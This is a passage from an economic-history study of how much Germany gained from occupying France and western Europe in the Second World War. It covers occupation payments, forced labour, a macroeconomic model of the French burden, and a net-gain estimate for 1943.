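
Factories in the conquered countries seem to have reached a limit by 1943. In Scherner's figures, Germany's imports of manufactured goods grew by about 30 percent in 1942 but only 3 percent in 1943, even though Germany was by then demanding more money from France and had a minister whose job was to get more out of French factories. Total imports rose almost as much in 1943 as in 1942, but nearly all of the 1943 increase was in food, raw materials and other unprocessed goods.

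Shortages of materials are the best-supported explanation for the lack of growth. Davie, drawing on Klemann and Kudryashov, writes that German offices tried in 1941 and 1942 to make French and Dutch companies regular suppliers to the armed forces. The companies filled orders from the materials and spare parts they had in stock. Once these ran out, the railways could not bring more, and subcontractors failed to deliver components to the main manufacturers. Davie concludes that the attempts failed and that Germany found it easier to move the machines and workers to Germany. That conclusion is too sweeping, since deliveries were still at their peak in 1943, but it is consistent with the lack of growth.

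The shortages all arose because conquest had cut France, Belgium and the Netherlands off from overseas trade, and France from most of what its colonies had supplied. Before the war France had imported a large part of its coal, much of it from Britain. Its own mines struggled under the occupation, and Davie traces the effects from the mines to the railways and then to the rest of the economy. Germany could replace only part of the missing coal. Most of French industry had no substitute for it, and a shortage of transport held up every other material too.

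Late mobilisation made the problem worse. In 1940 and 1941 western factories still had stocks, spare parts and idle workers. Scherner and White note that after a long slump, Dutch industry boomed on German orders in the first years of the occupation. But Germany was not yet trying to use all this capacity, and its forces had carried off stocks and machinery. By the time it sought full output, it had already used up much of what the factories needed.

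Allied bombing came too late to explain why suppliers began failing to deliver in 1941. British aircraft attacked the Renault works near Paris in March 1942 and the Peugeot works at Sochaux in July 1943. Raids on the railways were a much more serious problem in the spring of 1944, when the Allies were preparing the landings.

Slow work is harder to measure, because a mechanic who deliberately delays finishing a German lorry reduces output just as one waiting for a part does. According to Occhino and colleagues, Liberman blamed the decline on shortages of raw materials and thought resistance contributed little. The plateau in manufactured imports after 1942 fits his explanation but does not rule out slow work, because in 1943 Germany began conscripting large numbers of workers, which gave those who remained more reason to resent it.

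### Workers or factories

Speer wanted to keep French workers in French factories, while Fritz Sauckel, the labour chief, wanted them in Germany, which had an enormous need for workers. Spoerer (2001), in *Zwangsarbeit unter dem Hakenkreuz*, counts more than 5.7 million foreign civilians, 1.9 million prisoners of war and about 400,000 concentration camp prisoners working in Germany in July 1944. Together they made up almost 26 percent of all employees. In August 1944 foreign civilians and prisoners of war provided 46 percent of the workforce in farming and forestry, 34 percent in mining and 25 percent in industry.

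The first French workers to arrive in large numbers were prisoners of war. Occhino and colleagues write that Germany released nearly half of its two million French prisoners after the armistice and made the others work. In June 1942 Vichy began recruiting volunteers, and Germany freed one prisoner for every three skilled workers who went. Too few volunteered, so Vichy began forcing people to go. By the autumn of 1943 about 1.39 million French people were working in Germany. German labour statistics for August 1944 show about 1.25 million French workers, almost half of them prisoners of war, as well as about 250,000 Belgians and 270,000 Dutch.

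The cost of these workers to their employers varied greatly. By Pfister's figures, a Ruhr coal mine in February 1944 paid 12.53 RM a day in wages, taxes, insurance and lodging for a German and 13.44 RM for a civilian from western Europe. The westerner received less in cash, 6.60 RM against 8.72, but the mine had to house and feed him. A western prisoner of war cost only 6.57 RM. On cost alone, a western civilian was therefore worth employing only if he produced at least 7 percent more than a German, while a prisoner needed to produce only a little over half as much as a German. German employers rated most groups of prisoners above that level, so prisoners were in demand. Western civilians were probably a poor bargain at these wages, but by 1944 the mines could not get more Germans.

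France also helped to pay for its workers in Germany, because the wages they sent home passed through clearing. The clearing debt therefore already includes some of the value of foreign labour, and Buchheim criticises the East German historian Dietrich Eichholtz for adding the full value of this labour to the clearing debt and occupation costs.

One estimate, mentioned earlier, put the value of all foreign labour in Germany at about 10 percent of German war spending. French, Belgian and Dutch workers made up a little under a quarter of the foreign civilians and prisoners of war working there in August 1944. If that share held throughout the war and they were about as productive as the rest, their labour was worth between 2 and 3 percent of war spending. The true value may have been higher, because western Europeans were often more skilled than the average foreign worker. Even so, it was far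 less than the value of France's payments alone, which probably covered between a tenth and a seventh of the war's costs. Germany gained more from what western Europe produced at home than from western European workers in Germany.

Germany could still gain when Sauckel took French workers. Suppose an average French factory sent two-fifths of its output to Germany. If Sauckel took one of its workers, Germany lost two-fifths of that man's French output but gained everhe produced in Germany, so it gained overall even if he was only half as productive there. If his factory was idle for lack of coal, Germany lost nothing by moving him. But if he worked in an aircraft factory that delivered everything to Germany, Germany lost his entire output and gained only if he produced more in his new job.

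Conscripting a worker could also reduce a factory's output by more than he had produced himself. Sauckel wanted skilled workers, and a factory that lost its toolmakers might have to stop machines that dozens of others operated. Many young Frenchmen also left their jobs and went into hiding to avoid being sent to Germany, so neither country had their labour.

In September 1943 Speer and Jean Bichelonne, Vichy's minister of industrial production, agreed to exempt workers in listed factories from deportation. This protected the firms that mattered most to Germany and gave French workers a reason to seek jobs in them. The historian Mark Mazower, cited by Scherner and White, estimates that half of the French workforce was employed in the German war effort by 1943. His estimate must use a broad definition, since France had about 20 million workers before the war. But even if the share was only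 a quarter, several times as many French people were working for Germany in France as in Germany.

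## What an economic model says about the burden on France

Occhino and colleagues used their mathematical model to estimate how much worse off the payments and deliveries left French households, and whether another policy would have spared them some of the loss. The payments and deliveries alone don't show either. In their 2006 working paper and then in a 2008 article, they took Germany's demands as given and compared the loss under Vichy's policies with the loss under higher taxes or different postwar policies.

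### How the model works

The model is based on one that the economist Lee Ohanian had used to study American war finance. It treats France as a large number of identical households that live forever. Each year they decide how much to work, consume and save. They value consumption, leisure and a reserve of cash, and they give next year's satisfaction 2 percent less weight than this year's. The economy has only one good, which households can consume or invest as capital, meaning the machines and buildings that produce more of it.

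Firms make this good according to a production function:

y = k^θ × (An)^(1 − θ)

Here y is output, k is capital and n is labour. A is the level of technology, which grows by 2 percent a year, and θ is capital's share of income. Occhino and colleagues set θ at 0.33 because workers received about 67 percent of French national income in 1938 and in the 1950s. With that value, losing 10 percent of labour reduces output by about 7 percent if capital stays the same.

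The state has to cover its spending with taxes, borrowing or new money. Its budget for each year is:

Pg + (1 + r)B = t₁Wn + t₂Qk + t₃rB + T + B′ + (M′ − M)

The left side is what the state must pay. P is the price level and g is the quantity of goods the state buys, so Pg is its spending in francs. B is the debt it owes at the start of the year, and r is the interest rate on that debt. The right side is where the money comes from. W is the wage, Q is the rent firms pay for capital, and t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the tax rates on income from labour, capital and bonds. T is a lump-sum tax, which stays the same however much households work or save. B′ is the value of the new bonds the state sells, and M′ − M is the increase in the money supply during the year.

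Payments to Germany are part of g, along with Vichy's own spending. Germany used the money to buy French goods, so in the model the payments leave less French output for households to consume or invest. France loses these goods even if it borrows to make the payments, because borrowing changes only when households pay the taxes and how much those taxes discourage work and saving.

The debt also has to stop growing at some point. In peacetime, with state spending at 10 percent of output and taxes at 11 percent, France in the model can carry a debt of 86.4 percent of a year's output. Vichy's debt was much larger, so the main version of the model adds a lump-sum tax over the five years after the war, totaling 97 percent of a normal year's output. Nobody can avoid this tax by working less, so it adds nothing to the calculated burden, but no real government could have raised that much without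 doing harm.

### The missing fall in output

The number of people in productive work fell from 16.4 million to 14.1 million in 1940 because of war deaths, the capture of French soldiers, and the loss of Alsace and the Moselle. In the model's production function, this loss of workers lowers output by about 10 percent, but output had fallen by 45 percent by 1943, according to official figures.

If wages in the model are free to adjust, the payments make households poorer, so they work longer to protect their consumption and partly make up for the missing workers. Occhino and colleagues write that occupied France enjoys a boom in this version, although the results they describe show output staying roughly level. Neither outcome matches the actual collapse in output.

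They therefore added wage controls. Official figures show real wages falling from 100 in 1939 to 60 in 1944, but some people escaped the controls by working on farms or in the black market, so the model weights the controlled wage at 75 percent and the free-market wage at 25 percent. If the market wage had stayed at 100, the wage in the model would be 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 100, or 70. People work less at this wage, and firms cannot hire more labour than people offer. Output, investment and consumption then fall much further, though output still falls less than in the official figures. Black-market production probably accounts for part of the difference. Paul Sanders, a historian of the French black market, estimated that it averaged 20 percent of national output.

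The wage controls bring the model closer to the official figures, but perhaps for the wrong reason. The model contains no coal or raw materials, so a shortage of labour has to account for most of the decline. The procurement records suggest that factories lacked materials, as Liberman argued. The working paper also reports that workers' share of French national income rose from 70 percent in 1940 to 87 percent in 1943, which supports his view. If employers had been paying workers far less than they added to output, that share should have fallen. It would be expected to rise if machines stood idle while firms kept their staff, although business owners also had good reason to hide their profits, which would raise the measured share.

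The result also depends on how much people change their working hours when wages change. Occhino and colleagues assumed a strong response, as models of this kind usually do, but they acknowledge that studies of individual workers tend to find a weak one.

### The cost to households

The working paper measures the burden as the extra consumption households would need every year for twenty years to be as well off as they would have been without the war. Occhino and colleagues calculated the effect of each policy separately, holding everything else at its peacetime level.

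| Source of the loss | Cost (percent of yearly consumption for 20 years) |
|---|---|
| State spending, including payments to Germany | 16.27 |
| Prisoners of war and the labour draft | 3.08 |
| Wage and price controls | 2.46 |
| Higher taxes | 1.09 |
| Foreign trade | −0.57 |
| Growth of the money supply | −1.04 |
| All together | 19.96 |

The separate figures add up to slightly more than the total because the effects overlap. Money growth appears as a small gain only because inflation in the model is too low to reduce the value of people's cash.

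The calculation spreads the losses, which were heaviest during the war, over twenty years, so these figures do not mean that the French consumed a fifth less every year until 1960. Occhino and colleagues chose twenty years as the longest period a politician would care about. Over five years the loss would be 53.7 percent of consumption a year, and over an unlimited period 7.1 percent.

In the abstract of their working paper, Occhino and colleagues attribute a 16 percent cut in consumption to the occupation payments. But the 16 percent figure in the paper's table covers all state spending above the peacetime level of 10 percent of output, including Vichy's own spending and the cost of fighting Germany in early 1940. At 1939 prices, assuming inflation of 20 percent a year, payments to Germany made up a little under two-thirds of this additional spending between 1940 and 1944. If consumption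 fell roughly in proportion to this spending, the payments account for about 10 of the 16 percentage points. They were still the largest single burden, more than three times as large as the loss of the prisoners and drafted workers.

The abstract of the 2008 article gives no percentage, but in it Occhino and colleagues write that the payments required "a severe cut in consumption" and call their estimates a lower bound. The working paper's assumptions partly support calling them a lower bound. Households in the model know in 1939 everything that will happen until 1944, so they can prepare for it. Workers earn less than they produce, but they get the difference back as a lump sum. The tax that removes the debt after the war also does no economic damage. These assumptions make the total burden look smaller than it was. The 16 percent figure is less clearly a lower bound for the payments alone,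 because it includes so much other spending.

Nobody has statistics for total French consumption or investment during the war, so the model's main result cannot be checked against them. The best direct evidence comes from food rations. Milward found that in 1943 and 1944 the bread ration was 70 percent of prewar consumption, the fat ration 31 percent and the meat ration 18 percent. Some people could afford to buy more on the black market, but others could not. The model assumes identical households, so it misses differences such as those between a Paris clerk living on rations and a farmer selling butter at ten times the official price.

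### Would other policies have cost less?

Vichy covered less than a third of its total spending with taxes. The working paper tests what would have happened if Vichy had taxed income from labour and capital at a single, higher rate throughout the war.

| Wartime tax rate | Excess debt after the war (percent of a normal year's output) | Cost (percent of yearly consumption for 20 years) |
|---|---|---|
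| 20% | 101 | 20.1 |
| 30% | 60 | 21.8 |
| 40% | 31 | 24.3 |
| 50% | 15 | 27.7 |
| 57% | 11 | 30.7 |
| 70% | 24 | 38.3 |

Vichy's tax rates peaked at 16 percent on labour and almost 60 percent on capital. Higher rates leave less debt, but they also discourage work and investment, and no wartime rate would have covered the whole bill. Above 57 percent, the economy shrinks so much that the state ends up with more debt.

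Borrowing therefore looks much cheaper, but partly because the model assumes a harmless lump-sum tax after the war. Occhino and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if Vichy had survived and repaid the excess debt through ordinary taxes on labour and capital. It would have needed rates of about 30 percent for twenty years, bringing the total cost to 26.9 percent of consumption. Borrowing would still have cost less than the heaviest wartime taxes, but by about 4 percentage points instead of 11. If Vichy had instead returned to a tax rate of 11 percent, the excess debt would have grown to 372 percent of a year's output.

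A shorter war would have helped more. If Germany had won by the end of 1942 and the payments had stopped, the cost would have been 12.85 percent instead of 19.96. Many French people probably expected an early German victory. Until early 1943 investors paid similar prices for Vichy's bonds and the old republic's bonds, which suggests that they were not worried about a new government refusing to honour Vichy's debts. After that, the older bonds sold at a premium. The growth of debt and money in the short-war version also fits the actual figures better, so Occhino and colleagues suggest that the public planned for an early German victory and was then surprised. If so, the main version of their model is wrong to assume that savers had perfect foresight about the war.

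The model cannot test letting the franc collapse, the policy that might have hurt Germany most. It reasonably assumes that Germany wanted goods rather than francs, and so fixes what Germany took as a quantity of goods, which more inflation cannot reduce. The model also leaves out Vichy's policy of steering savings into government bonds, because households in the model would refuse to hold bonds that lost value every year. Inflation in the model averages 5.1 percent between 1939 and 1944, compared with 18.2 percent in official retail prices. The results support Vichy's choice to borrow instead of taxing more heavily, but they do not show whether it should have defended the franc. For the same reason, the 2.46 percent cost of wage and price controls does not account for the inflation they prevented.

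### How inflation reduced the debt

After Vichy, inflation rather than budget surpluses reduced the debt. Prices rose 40 to 60 percent a year in the immediate postwar years, and the debt fell from 181 percent of output in 1944 to 65 percent in 1947 and 51 percent in 1950. Taxes rose to 31 percent on labour and 27 percent on capital by 1950, but reconstruction and the new welfare state used up the revenue, and France had no budget surplus until 1959.

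Belgium had blocked most of its excess money within weeks of the liberation. France did nothing similar until 1948, when the government imposed a one-time tax on monetary assets and impounded all 5,000-franc notes. By then much of the debt was gone. Occhino and colleagues calculate that inflation alone would have reduced it from 247 percent of output in 1945 to 102 percent in 1948, while growth alone would have reduced it only to 162 percent. Marshall Plan aid made a difference of about 3 percent.

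A saver who put 10,000 francs into Vichy's bonds in 1944 could buy less than a third as much with the money after three years of 50 percent annual inflation. In the model, this loss costs the country nothing because every bondholder is also a taxpayer who would otherwise have had to repay the bonds. In France, bondholders and taxpayers were different people, so inflation moved the cost of the occupation from future taxpayers to anyone who had lent the state their savings, whether or not they had supported Vichy.

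Banks had bought many of these bonds. By 1942, short-term government bills made up 37 percent of the assets of Crédit Lyonnais, the largest deposit bank. The banks owed their depositors fixed sums in francs, so inflation reduced their debts along with their assets, and the depositors bore much of the loss. It is therefore doubtful that, as Occhino and colleagues suggest, losses on government debt had made the four largest deposit banks insolvent and that this explains why the state nationalised them in 1945.

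Foreign credit also eased the burden by letting France import more than it exported. The working paper estimates that postwar policies, including this credit, reduced the total cost from 19.96 to 16.03 percent of consumption by the end of 1947, and to 14.96 percent by 1951. Without foreign credit and aid, the cost would have stayed at almost 20 percent. These estimates somewhat overstate the relief because they treat long-term loans as gifts. The Marshall Plan accounts for only about 0.6 percentage points of the reduction.

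### Could Germany have taken more?

According to Wilson Quarterly, Occhino and colleagues concluded that the payments were probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact", but their model does not establish this. Germany's demands are one of its inputs, and it leaves out the possibility that officials would resign or people would revolt if the demands became too heavy. Revenue from wartime taxes peaks at a tax rate of 57 percent, which limits how much the state could raise that way, but Vichy could also borrow and print money.

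Other evidence suggests that France was close to a limit by 1943, when spending more from the occupation account no longer got Germany more goods. Wilson Quarterly reports that Germany took 92 percent of French oil and that adults were living on 1,500 calories a day. The labour draft was driving young men into the resistance. White's *The Long Shadow of Vichy* attributes the steady flow of resources to the collaboration of the French elite and the passivity of most of the population. Heavier demands would have put both at risk.

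But the limit differed between countries. By the German army's valuation, Belgium and the Netherlands both supplied more per head than France, and their ministries also kept working. Countries can also bear much more when they are fighting for themselves. The United States spent 188 percent of a prewar year's output on the Second World War, while France paid Germany 111 percent, although American output was growing and French output was shrinking.

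The claim is hard to defend for the first part of the occupation, because Germany was not yet spending all the francs it received and French factories had spare capacity. By 1943 the factories were short of coal. If Germany had been able to send more, it might have got more out of France without further straining the French state.

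## Whether the gains exceeded Germany's costs

The German army's researchers valued what France had supplied by March 1944 at about 35 billion RM. Germany's net gain was smaller, because that figure doesn't subtract what it spent on defeating France, occupying it and keeping French factories running. Good records exist for some of these costs, but only rough estimates for others. The largest cost was defending the coast, which perhaps should not be counted.

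### The cost of the campaign

Between 10 May and 31 August 1940, German forces in the west lost 30,093 men killed, 117,615 wounded and 16,556 missing, according to bpb's *Die personellen Verluste der deutschen Wehrmacht auf dem westlichen Kriegsschauplatz*. The total of 164,264 was about three-quarters of all German casualties in the first year of the war, and it probably includes airmen lost over Britain that summer. It was still a small number for the defeat of three countries, given that Germany had lost about twice as many men at Verdun in 1916 without taking the town.

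The campaign also used up ammunition, fuel, tanks and aircraft, but Germany captured a great deal. Milward's estimate of the captured French military equipment comes to about 4 billion RM at his fair exchange rate for 1939. The equipment was worth less to Germany, because French guns needed French shells. The army researchers in Buchheim did not try to value it, and they put the raw materials captured in France at only about 255 million RM. Even so, the booty probably repaid a good part of the campaign's material cost.

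Germany could have avoided the campaign's losses by not attacking in May 1940, so they count as a cost of the decision to invade. By July it had already suffered them, whether it then stayed in France or left. The estimate below includes the casualties, which makes the occupation less likely to appear profitable.

### The cost of holding France

France cost very little to administer. Wilson Quarterly reports that fewer than 40,000 Germans, mostly men too old or unfit for the front, ran the whole country until an Allied invasion began to threaten in 1943, or about one German for every thousand French people. Vichy's officials and police did most of the work, and French taxpayers paid them. White attributes the small number of troops needed to Pétain's willingness to collaborate, which kept the population passive. To preserve this arrangement, Germany held back the French fascists, because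 putting them in power would have alienated people who were otherwise prepared to go along.

The 40,000 were administrators, and there were always many more German soldiers in France. The occupation account paid for most of what these soldiers needed, but a considerable share went to the war in the east, the subject of Boldorf and Scherner's *France's Occupation Costs and the War in the East* (2012). That share matters when comparing gains with costs because it replaced German money, whereas spending on holding France only covered a cost that the occupation had created.

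The French economic institute's upper limit for a justified occupation charge is 12 percent of what France paid into the account. In the later years, soldiers' personal expenses made up 18 to 25 percent of the German army's spending in France, though this includes all soldiers in the country, whatever their duties.

The third comes from the Netherlands, the only country where Germany kept separate accounts for the two purposes. In the financial year 1942/43, the Dutch paid 1,640 million RM in "internal" occupation costs, for German troops and other needs inside the country, and 600 million RM in "external" costs. External costs were 27 percent of the total, down from 37 percent the year before. The Dutch paid part of these external costs in gold until they had none left. Both percentages are minimums for the share used outside the Netherlands, because internal payments could also buy goods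 for use elsewhere.

When France paid for a German soldier's upkeep, this could also save Germany money. If his division had come from the eastern front to rest, Germany would otherwise have had to feed and house him elsewhere. Buchheim argues that occupation payments mostly covered things the German government would otherwise have had to fund itself. He calculates that from the start of the war to March 1944, the occupation costs of all the conquered countries, including the contributions from occupied Poland and the Czech lands, equalled a third of German tax revenue but only about a tenth of the German government's total spending.

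### Who should pay for the coast

By June 1944 Germany had almost sixty divisions in France, Belgium and the Netherlands, far more than it needed to control the population. They were there to fight the British and the Americans. The occupation of western Europe looks extremely profitable by 1944 if none of these divisions are counted as a cost of exploiting the region, but unprofitable if all of them are.

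One way to decide which costs to count against the gains from occupation is to ask which ones Germany could have saved by leaving. Leaving would have freed the administrators, the police and the men guarding railways and depots, so their cost counts. Germany would still have had to pay for the divisions resting from the eastern front and, in 1940, for the army preparing to invade Britain, which is why the French and Belgian negotiators objected to paying for that army.

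The coastal divisions are harder to classify, because Germany would have needed some of those troops even if it had left France. It was at war with Britain from 1939 and with the United States from December 1941, and their armies could have landed in France unopposed and marched to the German border. But that border was far shorter than the coast from the Netherlands to Spain, and Germany had already fortified it. Some of the coastal divisions, and nearly all of the Atlantic Wall, were therefore extra costs of keeping France.

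Besides these extra costs, the conquests brought military benefits that do not appear in any financial accounts. The French coast gave Germany submarine bases and airfields for its war against Britain. The defeat of France also removed an army that had tied down a large German force on the border during the first winter of the war.

The fortifications also distort the accounts. Germany paid French companies for work on the Atlantic Wall from the occupation account, so the Wall counts as part of the French contribution, even though its only benefit to Germany was to protect its other gains. Scherner and White note that a full account of German construction in the occupied countries would also have to include the provisions for the soldiers and forced workers who took part.

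### Coal and other supplies from Germany

French factories needed coal and materials to work for Germany, and some of these had to come from Germany. The clearing deficit already accounts for these supplies, so subtracting them from it would count them twice.

Germany was short of coal too, so a tonne sent to a French steelworks might have been worth much more to the war effort in the Ruhr than its official price. But through clearing, Germany received more than four francs' worth of goods for every franc's worth it sent. The exchange would have become a loss only if German supplies were worth over four times their price, relative to French goods, even without counting what Germany bought through the occupation account.

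According to the army researchers' figures, Germany gained far less from the occupied Soviet territories than from France. Up to March 1944 the territories supplied raw materials worth about 725 million RM, while Germany sent them machinery and tools worth 500 million and coal worth 35 million, leaving a gain of only 190 million RM. Germany gained more from food, receiving deliveries worth almost 4 billion RM against 500 million in German supplies. But the territories' total recorded contribution, including labour, was 4.5 billion RM, about an eighth of France's, and Germany had its largest army fighting there. The researchers thought unrecorded deliveries were worth billions more, but even with these the total would still be far below France's.

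### A net estimate for 1943

There is enough information to attempt a balance for France in 1943. The army researchers valued the goods and services Germany bought through the occupation account at 7.6 billion RM. They did not give the clearing debt by calendar year, so this report estimates its increase in 1943 from their figures for two longer periods. Eight months of the increase between September 1942 and August 1943, plus four months of the increase between September 1943 and March 1944, comes to 3.1 billion RM, assuming an even pace within each period. Total receipts were therefore 10.7 billion RM.

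The clearing debt counts as a gain because Germany never repaid it. The London debt agreement of 1953 postponed all such claims until a final settlement of reparations, and they were still postponed when Buchheim wrote in 1986.

On the cost side, the estimate needs three assumptions.

The first concerns how much of the occupation account was spent only on holding and defending France. The lowest figure in the table is 12 percent, based on the French institute's limit. The middle figure is half, which allows for coastal troops and fortifications. The highest is the entire account, which cannot be right because the account also paid for the war in the east.

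The second is the number of Germans whom the occupation kept from productive work. The lowest case is 100,000, with 40,000 administrators and 60,000 police and guards. The other cases are 300,000 and 500,000, which include increasing shares of the coastal forces. A German miner in the Ruhr cost his employer 12.53 RM a day in early 1944, so 300 days of his work were presumably worth at least 3,760 RM to the mine. The calculation uses that sum for each man, though it is probably too high for the administrators, many of whom were old or unfit.

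The third cost is the output that Germany lost in 1943 because of the casualties of 1940, which is a very narrow measure of the deaths. If all the missing were dead and a third of the wounded never worked again, Germany had lost about 86,000 workers. That figure also overstates the loss, since some of the missing had been taken prisoner and came home after the armistice.

| France, 1943 (billion RM) | Control of the population only | Half of the account | The whole account |
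|---|---|---|---|
| Bought through the occupation account | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Growth of the clearing debt | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Spending that served only to hold France | −0.9 | −3.8 | −7.6 |
| Output lost by keeping Germans in France | −0.4 | −1.1 | −1.9 |
| Output lost through the casualties of 1940 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Net gain | 9.1 | 5.5 | 0.9 |

Germany gained in all three cases. Even if it had spent every franc in the occupation account on holding France, the clearing deficit alone would have covered the remaining costs, unless the occupation kept more than about 735,000 Germans from other work. The calculation also understates Germany's gain in one respect, because it deducts both the soldiers' upkeep and everything they could have produced at home, even though they would have needed upkeep there too.

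The middle case seems the most reasonable, though the true figure could easily be 2 billion RM higher or lower. This estimate leaves out the housing that France provided for German troops and, except for the wages they sent home, French workers and prisoners in Germany. Including these would raise the gain. The estimate also leaves out two costs to Germany, the steel it supplied for the coastal defences and the subsidies it had begun to pay on some French imports because French prices had risen so much. The researchers thought those subsidies were still fairly small in early 1944.

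Other years give different results. In 1941 the clearing debt grew by only about 1 billion RM, so the harshest assumptions give a loss of 1.2 billion, while the middle ones give a gain of 3.3 billion. Many German troops in France left for the east that year, which makes the harsh assumptions even less realistic for 1941 than for 1943. In the first half of 1944 receipts were still high, but so many divisions had arrived to meet the invasion that the result depends almost entirely on who should pay for defending the coast.

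Under the middle assumptions, about half of what Germany took from France in 1943 was net gain. Counting only that net gain would lower Liberman's estimate of a conquered economy's value from half that of a domestic economy to about a quarter. This comparison is a little unfair, because Germany also had to police and defend its own territory, and nobody subtracts those costs from the 60 percent of German output that went into the war. A fair figure for France is probably between a quarter and a half.

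### Could Germany have done better by trading?

In the last years before the war, Germany bought roughly half a billion RM of goods a year from France, Belgium and the Netherlands combined, and paid for them with exports. By the army researchers' valuation, the same countries supplied 56 billion RM without payment between the invasion and March 1944, or nearly 15 billion a year. Even if occupation costs used up half of this, the net annual gain would still have been more than ten times the prewar trade.

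That comparison makes conquest look more profitable than it was, because Germany could have chosen to trade much more before the war. It was short of foreign currency largely because it was making weapons instead of goods for export. White notes that its reserves were tiny compared with what it needed to buy for rearmament. Without rearmament, Germany would have needed fewer imports for its arms factories and had more to export.

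The comparison also depends on the date chosen. By May 1940 Germany could no longer trade with France, since the two countries had been at war for eight months. Belgium and the Netherlands were still neutral and still trading with Germany, so continued trade with them was a real alternative to conquest. The countries that Germany did not invade offer a guide to what these two might have supplied as neutrals.

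Relative to a year's output, France's payments were about ten times as large as Switzerland's unpaid credit to Germany. If half of the payments were net gain, Germany still got about five times as much from France by this measure as from Swiss credit. But Germany needed no soldiers to collect from Switzerland, and Swiss factories kept working in a country that had not been invaded.

Sweden was a different case because Germany valued it for what it sold rather than how much it lent. German steelmakers needed Swedish iron ore, which Germany got in exchange for coal and other goods. An invasion might have brought the ore for less, but it would have risked sabotage at the mines and required another garrison. Germany could not set the terms as it did in France. Scherner and White explain that Germany negotiated wartime prices with neutrals and allies, so it could press for better terms, but its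 partners could also ask for more. German officials feared that expensive imports from southern and south-eastern Europe would bring inflation into Germany, and they disagreed about how to deal with rising prices there.

Denmark's status was between that of a neutral and a conquered country. Germany occupied it in April 1940, but it kept its own government until August 1943 and officially paid no occupation costs. Instead, the Danish central bank lent the German troops the money they spent. The table below uses the army researchers' valuations for the period up to March 1944.

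| Country | Contribution (billion RM) | Per inhabitant (RM) |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 4.9 | 1,650 |
| Netherlands | 12.0 | 1,340 |
| Belgium | 9.3 | 1,130 |
| France | 35.1 | 880 |
| Denmark | 2.5 | 650 |

Denmark's occupation was much milder than France's, yet it supplied about three-quarters as much per head. Danish industry delivered only about a tenth of its output to Germany, but Denmark mainly sold food, and more than half of its contribution was credit for German troops in Denmark. The amount also rose as the occupation became harsher, with the credit for the troops increasing from 290 million RM in 1942/43 to 666 million in 1943/44.

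Norway ranks first by this measure but was probably the least profitable of the five, so a ranking by gross transfer can be close to the reverse of a ranking by net gain. The researchers remarked that Norway could pay so much only because Germany subsidised it. By March 1944 Norway owed Germany 132 million RM on the clearing account, whereas Germany owed money to the other four. Germany also kept several hundred thousand troops in Norway, which had a population of about 3 million, and much of the Norwegian contribution must have gone to supporting and housing those troops.

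The Danish case suggests that Germany could have governed France, Belgium and the Netherlands more gently without losing most of what it took. It does not show that Germany could have got the same through trade, because the Danes gave credit to an army already in their country.

The army researchers likened Germany's free imports from the Netherlands to the way Britain was financing its imports from Canada. Canada gave Britain a billion dollars' worth of supplies in 1942, without Britain having to occupy it. But few countries were willing to supply Germany in this way, partly because of how it treated its neighbours.

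### Why historians disagree

In *The New Order and the French Economy* (1970), Milward judged that exploiting France was profitable for Germany and used this finding to challenge the liberal belief that conquest cannot pay. Liberman reached the same conclusion for western Europe as a whole. Both rely mainly on the size of the payments and the small effort needed to collect them. Occhino and colleagues agree about the effort, writing that collaboration let Germany seize resources peacefully and at low cost. The estimate for 1943 supports the view that exploiting France was profitable, although the gain was much smaller than the gross transfer.

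Tooze's *The Wages of Destruction* gives a gloomier account. The victories of 1940 gave Germany control of a continent that could not feed or fuel itself. Coal was short, and the blockade cut off the oil, grain and animal feed that western Europe had bought overseas. Germany had hardly any oil to spare. Hunger also limited how much workers could produce. By White's figures, adult rations in France fell from 2,500 calories a day before the war to 1,200 at their lowest.

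Liberman also recognised the shortages, so the two sides disagree less about the facts than they might seem to. Their main factual dispute is over how much western factories contributed to German arms production, and Scherner's evidence on this supports Milward and Liberman over Tooze.

The rest of the disagreement comes from different standards of comparison. Milward and Liberman asked whether Germany was stronger with western Europe than without it, while Tooze asked whether it was strong enough to defeat Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States. A blockaded France producing little more than half its prewar output could add several billion RM a year to Germany's resources and still leave Germany far behind its enemies.

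Shortages reduced what France could produce, but they also made each lorry or tonne of bauxite that reached Germany more valuable, because Germany could not buy it anywhere else. White, who relies on Tooze's account of Germany's lack of raw materials, finds it hard to imagine how Germany could have supplied a two-front war without the resources of occupied Europe.

The invasion of the Soviet Union is better treated as a separate conquest, one that failed by any standard. Tooze's argument implies that if the lack of grain and oil in the conquered west helped drive Germany to invade, part of the invasion's cost should be counted against the western conquests, which would upset the whole calculation. German planners did hope to feed the continent from Ukraine, but Hitler had wanted land in the east since the 1920s and would hardly have given it up if France had been self-sufficient. Buchheim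 thinks that Hitler confused a country's natural wealth with what its economy produces. A conqueror who does not want to ruin a country can take only from its yearly output, and output per worker was much higher in western Europe than in the east.

### The gains from the west and the cost of the war

Occupation was profitable for Germany, but the war as a whole was not. Funds from abroad covered a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs, and Germans paid the rest. Before Germany had lost a battle in the east, ordinary Germans were already giving up far more for the war than they got back from France. By Angell's standard, the prosperity of citizens, the conquests had not paid by the time the war ended, and only a long and peaceful period of exploitation after a victory could have changed that.

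Measured by state power, Germany's gains from occupying western Europe exceeded its costs. The French contribution gave the regime resources that it would otherwise have had to take from its own people or do without. Germany sent much of this to the eastern front and lost it there, but that later waste does not mean the occupation itself was a net loss.

For the German population, though, the extra resources may have done more harm than good. They helped the regime keep fighting after 1942 or 1943, when it no longer had a realistic chance of winning. About half of the German soldiers killed in the war died in its last ten months.

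After the defeat the Allies occupied Germany and charged it for the upkeep of their troops, and Buchheim compares this occupation with Germany's occupation of France. Between 1940 and 1943 France had to pay 490 billion francs in occupation costs, or 612 RM per inhabitant at the official rate, which was 30 percent more than the French state collected in taxes. The western zones of Germany paid 420 marks per inhabitant from 1946 to 1949, or 35 percent of their tax revenue. West Germans complained bitterly about this, but over the same years the western Allies sent their zones more than 4 billion dollars in aid. Even after allowing for the factories and patents the Allies took as reparations, Buchheim thinks that western Germany may have received more from its occupiers through foreign trade and aid than it gave them.

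## Why industrial societies may be easy to exploit

Germany came out ahead in France partly because it needed so few of its own people to run the country. Liberman did not think this was peculiar to France. In *The Spoils of Conquest* (1993), an article that preceded his book, he argued that ruthless invaders could do the same in other industrial societies. His argument rests on four premises:

1. An industrial society produces far more than its people need to survive, so an occupier can take a large share before they starve.
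2. Most people live on wages and buy their food, and factories depend on coal, power and transport. An occupier who controls these supplies can cut off anyone who refuses to work, whereas a peasant family can hide its grain and live on it.
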